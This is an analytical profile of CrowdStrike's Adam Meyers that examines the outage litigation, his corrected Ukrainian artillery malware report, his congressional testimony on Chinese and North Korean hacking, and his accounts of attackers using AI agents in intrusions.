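William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked how CrowdStrike would make the victims whole. He thought the prospect of paying damages was the main reason such an outage probably wouldn't happen again. Meyers said the company was helping customers get their systems running. Timmons asked again, mentioning insurance and suggesting that lawyers might have told Meyers not to discuss it. Meyers apologised again and said that CrowdStrike had to earn back the trust it had lost, but he never said whether it would compensate anyone. His caution is easy to understand, since investors and airline passengers had already sued.

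The largest known dispute is with Delta. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026) reports that the airline cancelled an estimated 7,000 flights in five days, compared with about 1,500 at United Airlines. Delta, which puts its losses at more than $500 million, sued CrowdStrike in October 2024 for gross negligence, breach of contract and computer trespass, among other claims. CrowdStrike argued that its contract with Delta and Georgia law both limit its liability. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let most of the claims go ahead.

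CrowdStrike and Microsoft both blame Delta's slow recovery on its old computer systems and its refusal of help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Delta and CrowdStrike disagree about what help was available. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said that CrowdStrike had offered only free consulting advice, while CrowdStrike said that Kurtz, its chief executive, had contacted Bastian personally and heard nothing back (Fortune, 2024). Delta's disruption lasted much longer than other airlines', which suggests that something about its own systems made matters worse, and Bastian said that it relied on Windows more than they did. But CrowdStrike's update caused the crashes, so a court could reasonably hold Delta and CrowdStrike each responsible for part of the loss.

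That case has not reached a verdict. The two sides were still gathering evidence in March 2026, and in June The Atlanta Journal-Constitution described the question of blame as pending, with each company suing the other. That same month, the US Transportation Department closed its investigation into Delta's treatment of passengers and sought no penalties, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* (2026). The department's decision doesn't settle who should pay for the outage.

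CrowdStrike has done better against the other plaintiffs. In June 2025, a federal judge dismissed the passengers' claims because a law deregulating the airlines overrides state-law claims about airline services (CrowdStrike, 2025). The passengers appealed, and their case was still pending a year later. In January 2026, another ruling ended the investors' suit accusing the company of misleading them. The judge found that the investors had not shown that the company intended to defraud them, according to SecurityWeek. Neither ruling decided whether CrowdStrike had tested the update properly.

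CrowdStrike recorded about $178 million in expenses related to the outage over the two financial years to January 2026, after insurance. That is roughly 3 percent of Parametrix's estimate of the losses, and it includes legal and professional fees as well as any money for victims. The company also gave out "customer commitment packages" and offered some customers settlements. It describes the settlement offers as immaterial, meaning too small to matter to its accounts, and says its insurers will cover them in full. The deterrent that Timmons had in mind has so far been fairly weak, though a large award to Delta would strengthen it.

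Customers' insurers have borne some of the loss instead. United claimed on its cyber insurance, and seven insurers paid, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). United is suing the eighth, Homesite, over a share of $5 million. Homesite argues that others have already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

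## His public warnings about states, criminals and AI

Much of Meyers's job is explaining hackers to people who don't study them. He gives interviews, presents the figures in CrowdStrike's annual threat reports, co-hosts the company's podcast, Adversary Universe, and briefs officials. Besides the hearing on the outage, he testified to a Senate subcommittee in November 2024 and to the House Committee on Homeland Security in January 2025, both times mainly about China.

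CrowdStrike makes money when people worry about hackers, so Meyers, as its spokesman, has a reason to describe threats as new, growing and hard to stop. He can do this without lying, by picking the most frightening of several true figures or describing a cautious finding in dramatic words. Some of the platforms he speaks on also have commercial ties to the company. His latest remarks on AI come from an interview at CrowdStrike's conference with theCUBE, a paid media partner for the event, though the disclosure under Nicole's article says CrowdStrike had no editorial control.

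The usual reply is that CrowdStrike sees things other people can't. Meyers's Senate testimony, *Big Hacks & Big Tech* (2024), lists among CrowdStrike's customers eight of the top ten financial firms, thousands of smaller businesses and many parts of the federal government. Few journalists or academics have a comparable view of what intruders do inside networks. That is a good reason to listen to him, but outsiders can't examine the data, so it matters a great deal which of his claims others have been able to check.

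### The Ukrainian artillery report

On 22 December 2016, in CrowdStrike's *Danger Close*, Meyers reported that Russian hackers had tampered with a phone app that Ukrainian gunners relied on. Yaroslav Sherstyuk, an artillery officer, had written the app to help aim the D-30, a Soviet-era howitzer. It cut aiming time from minutes to under 15 seconds, and Sherstyuk said it had about 9,000 users. According to Meyers, the hackers, known as FANCY BEAR, had hidden a spying program called X-Agent in a copy of the app and spread it on Ukrainian military forums from late 2014. X-Agent could collect a phone's communications and rough location, which might have helped Russian forces find the guns.

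CrowdStrike's analysts had taken apart the infected copy and found that the hidden program communicated with its operators much as Windows versions of X-Agent did, and used a very similar encryption key. The company knew of no group other than FANCY BEAR that used X-Agent, which it had linked to the break-in at the Democratic National Committee earlier that year. Meyers said the finding strengthened the case that FANCY BEAR worked for Russian military intelligence, since Russian forces in eastern Ukraine would want to know where the guns were.

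He also wrote that Ukraine had lost over 80 percent of its D-30s, the highest share for any of its artillery pieces, and that the infected app had had "deadly repercussions". This part was discredited within three months. The 80 percent figure came from a Russian blogger who had cited estimates by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank. CrowdStrike had not checked the figure with the institute. When the broadcaster Voice of America did, IISS said it had never attributed the drop in its estimates to combat. It had reassessed Ukraine's holdings and moved some units to another category, and most of the drop came before the war.

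Ukraine's defence ministry said that the real losses were several times smaller and that hacking had not caused them. Sherstyuk called the report "delusional" and said that CrowdStrike had never contacted him. Jeffrey Carr, a cyberwarfare consultant, said that people outside Russia had obtained X-Agent's source code, so its presence didn't prove that Russians were responsible.

CrowdStrike revised the report on 23 March 2017. VOA's *Cyber Firm Rewrites Part of Disputed Russian Hacking Report* (2017) confirms that the company replaced the 80 percent figure with combat losses of 15 to 20 percent, which it attributed to IISS. CrowdStrike also deleted a statement that the infected app might have contributed to the losses. Meyers's announcement now has a correction at the top, but the old figure remains further down.

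The company said that the revision did not affect its core finding, that the app contained malware, and that other security researchers had confirmed the technical evidence. It is right on the first point, because the number of howitzers Ukraine lost doesn't affect whether the app contained malware. Carr's objection weakens the argument from the code alone. But whoever infected the app wanted to spy on Ukrainian gunners, and few people outside Russia and its allies had a reason to do that.

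The claim that the app led to guns being destroyed has much less support left. CCDCOE's *Use of malware to track and target Ukrainian artillery units (2014-2016)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited research centre, notes that separatist units still needed drones to find exact positions, though the app's data might have made their attacks more frequent and precise. CrowdStrike's special access to data was a good reason to believe Meyers about the malware, but it gave him no special knowledge of howitzers, and he repeated a striking number about them that he could have corrected with one phone call.

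### China and the telephone networks

Meyers told the senators in November 2024 that Chinese hacking had developed over two decades from crude "smash and grab" raids into skilled operations against well-defended companies. He dated one change to about 2015, when China began to rely less on military units and more on contractors working for the Ministry of State Security. Another change came in 2021, when new rules required anyone who finds an unknown software flaw in a Chinese hacking competition to report it to the government within 48 hours. Meyers thought intelligence agencies then probably got to use some of these flaws. American researchers normally report flaws to the software's maker so that it can fix them.

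The main news in his testimony was LIMINAL PANDA, a group that spies on telephone networks. CrowdStrike published its research on the group the same day. Phone companies have to place some trust in one another's networks to connect calls and let customers roam, and LIMINAL PANDA exploited that trust to get from one company into another. Its tools collected subscribers' details, text messages and call records. Meyers thought the group was partly trying to watch particular people.

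He was more careful about Salt Typhoon, which was then in the news. At the first hearing, in November, he said only that its targets fitted what CrowdStrike had seen before and that he expected to say more as details emerged. By January he was ready to connect it with OPERATOR PANDA.

US officials had reached similar conclusions about the general danger. At the January hearing, Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, recalled a former FBI director's warning that Volt Typhoon was preparing to damage American infrastructure. He also said the Cyber Safety Review Board was investigating Salt Typhoon's breach of nine telecommunications companies. For LIMINAL PANDA, Meyers cited only his own company's research.

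His figures are harder to assess. In written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security, he said that Chinese intrusions had risen 150 percent in 2024 "across all sectors on average". They rose 50 percent in the three sectors that Chinese groups attacked most (government, technology and telecommunications), and 200 to 300 percent in some less frequently targeted sectors, such as media and manufacturing. If the 150 percent is a simple average of the sectors, a sector with few intrusions counts as much as government, and the total number of intrusions probably rose by less. Meyers didn't say how CrowdStrike had calculated the figure, or whether it had allowed for growth in its number of customers.

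The number of active groups, however, fell. In November he said that CrowdStrike had recently observed 31 PANDAs, and in January the figure was 20. Fewer groups can carry out more intrusions, so the figures don't contradict each other, but he did not explain the fall or say what counted as recent.

### What he asked Congress for

Meyers wanted federal agencies to have the best security tools, and suggested tax credits or rebates to help small businesses afford "best-in-class" ones. He advised companies to monitor their computers, guard against stolen logins and bring their security records together in one system. The conflict of interest is clearest here, because CrowdStrike sells products for this. The advice may well be sound, since he said that compromised logins were central to most of the attacks CrowdStrike had dealt with. But he did not include prompt software updates in his advice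 to companies, though they usually cost much less than new security products.

He also called for more takedowns, in which the authorities seize or disable the servers that hackers use. He said threats had worsened faster than the government's capacity for such operations, and asked what it would take to carry out five or ten times as many. He pointed to two law enforcement operations in 2024, Endgame and one against the ransomware group LockBit. Afterwards CrowdStrike saw sharp falls in spam and in activity by infected computers, and criminals had to look for other ways into systems.

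This is decent evidence that takedowns disrupt criminals for a while. It doesn't show that ten times as many would have a lasting effect, and Meyers said only that it "may take that scale". Takedowns can also be slow to arrange. In September 2026 he told theCUBE about a joint operation with law enforcement against Sality, a network of infected computers that had run for 23 years. The operation had taken a decade to put together.

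In January 2025, Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, asked Meyers to comment on the security industry's inability to strike back at hackers. Meyers said that the industry was primarily defensive and should support the police, intelligence agencies and armed forces, which have the authority to act. Higgins then asked for a yes or no answer on whether companies could identify an attacker and strike if Congress gave them that authority. "We have the visibility to identify them," Meyers replied, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security, but he did not say whether companies could strike.

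His own Senate testimony contains a good argument for caution. CrowdStrike was tracking 17 networks of hijacked devices that Chinese groups used to hide where their attacks came from, some made up of thousands of routers in homes and small offices. A company that hit back at the machine attacking it might cut off the internet connection of a home or small office, even if it knew which group was responsible. Another witness, the retired admiral Mark Montgomery, also wanted attacks on Chinese hacking infrastructure, but he wanted the government to carry them out and acknowledge them publicly. Meyers said in 2026 that "we do need to bring the fight to the bad guys", though responsibly. This is compatible with his answer to Higgins if the authorities take the lead.

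### North Korean workers on American payrolls

Members of the North Korean group FAMOUS CHOLLIMA get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. An accomplice in the United States often keeps the laptop that the employer sends, and the worker uses it from abroad, so the employer sees an American connection. Sometimes the accomplice keeps many such laptops in one house, which investigators call a laptop farm.

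Meyers told the House committee that these workers earn money for the North Korean government and often try to steal intellectual property. CrowdStrike's threat hunters responded to 304 incidents involving the group in 2024, and nearly 40 percent of those incidents were insider operations.

The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a scheme that placed North Korean workers at more than 100 American companies, used the stolen identities of at least 80 people and brought in over $5 million. These figures come from one criminal case, so they are neither CrowdStrike's count of FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's victims nor a national total. They do support Meyers's statement to Congress that numerous American companies had hired such workers.

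On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, two arrests and searches of more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. Agents had seized about 187 devices. CrowdStrike (2026) said the same day that it had worked with the FBI to disrupt several farms run by FAMOUS CHOLLIMA. Brett Leatherman of the FBI called coordination with the private sector "central to this operation" but did not name CrowdStrike, so the size of its contribution is known only from the company's own account. Some press reports adopted CrowdStrike's name for the group, including *US raids laptop farms used to funnel $3 million to North Korea* (Woollacott, 2026).

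It is less clear how much money the raids cut off. Otto (2026), in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*, reported that the Texas farms helped take $3 million from 70 employers. But prosecutors gave those figures in their case against two Americans accused of helping the workers. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*, asked the Justice Department whether that case was linked to the raids and got no answer.

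Researchers expected the disruption from the raids to be short-lived, according to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*. That seems likely, because the workers abroad kept their skills and mostly needed new accomplices and laptops. Meyers could reasonably take this as support for more frequent raids, but it also suggests that employers' checks on new hires matter at least as much.

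### AI in attacks

Meyers was measured in his early warnings about AI. At the September 2024 hearing on the outage, he said that attackers used it mainly for disinformation and to speed up their research, and that AI-written malware was "not there". Two months later, he told the Senate that attackers were increasingly looking to use AI to find software flaws and carry out intrusions at scale. In January 2025, he added that Iran's government wanted language models to help find and exploit flaws. When Carlos Gimenez, a Florida Republican, asked whether he agreed that defenders were adopting AI far faster than attackers could weaponise it, he said "Yes, absolutely."

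These fairly calm statements also suited CrowdStrike, which sells AI-based defences. Meyers had told the senators that such tools outperformed older ones "by a wide margin". A security company can profit from confidence in its products as well as from fear, so its spokesman's reassuring claims need checking too.

By September 2026 his account was very different. He told theCUBE that he had seen AI agents run entire intrusions "in minutes from start to finish". These agents are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out their own steps. In one case, an agent used by a group called VAULT PANDA had issued 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, about one every three seconds. A criminal group, REVENANT SPIDER, had also used an agent in an intrusion, and Meyers said agents were now part of ransomware operations.

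He also said that CrowdStrike had tracked "something like 26 agentic adversaries" in the previous 30 days, more than in the year before that. Nicole's article doesn't define the term, so the figure is weak evidence of how fast attackers are adopting agents. The 26 might include activity clusters as well as named groups, and a group that tried an agent once might count the same as one that relies on agents for whole break-ins. Some of the increase could also come from analysts getting better at recognising agents. The headline of Bang's interview with Meyers, also from 2026, mentions six agents, perhaps meaning six tools, since several groups can use the same one.

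CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published on 29 October, gives a more specific case. Zorz (2026), in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, reports that VAPOR PANDA, a Chinese group, attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days with ARTEX, a system for coordinating AI agents. A main agent assigned tasks to others, which kept a shared record of their findings. Most of the work ran on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications providers and American defence companies.

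CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers got into and kept working in only nine of the 200 targets. The agents did not run the whole campaign by themselves. A person gave them instructions in Chinese when there were decisions to make and, in an attack on a Greek government body, supplied stolen data from earlier years that they needed to get in. The techniques were familiar, which supports Meyers's view that AI's main contribution so far is speed.

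CrowdStrike had unusually direct evidence, because the attackers' server sometimes exposed their tools and the agents' transcripts. But Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek Against 200+* (2026) points out that neither CrowdStrike nor the news site BleepingComputer cited confirmation from a government or a victim. According to Zorz, CrowdStrike cited a Microsoft report on a different group using ARTEX.

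Kaspersky, a competitor of CrowdStrike, found much the same division of labour in a separate campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. Chinese-speaking attackers broke in by hand, looked around for a day and waited two weeks before installing an agent. The agent completed some stages within minutes, but needed three to four days to take over the accounts that controlled the network. Kaspersky also profits from fear of hackers, but it used its own evidence and had no reason to promote CrowdStrike. Its findings make it hard to dismiss agent-run attacks as a sales pitch, although this attack was much slower than the ones Meyers talked about.
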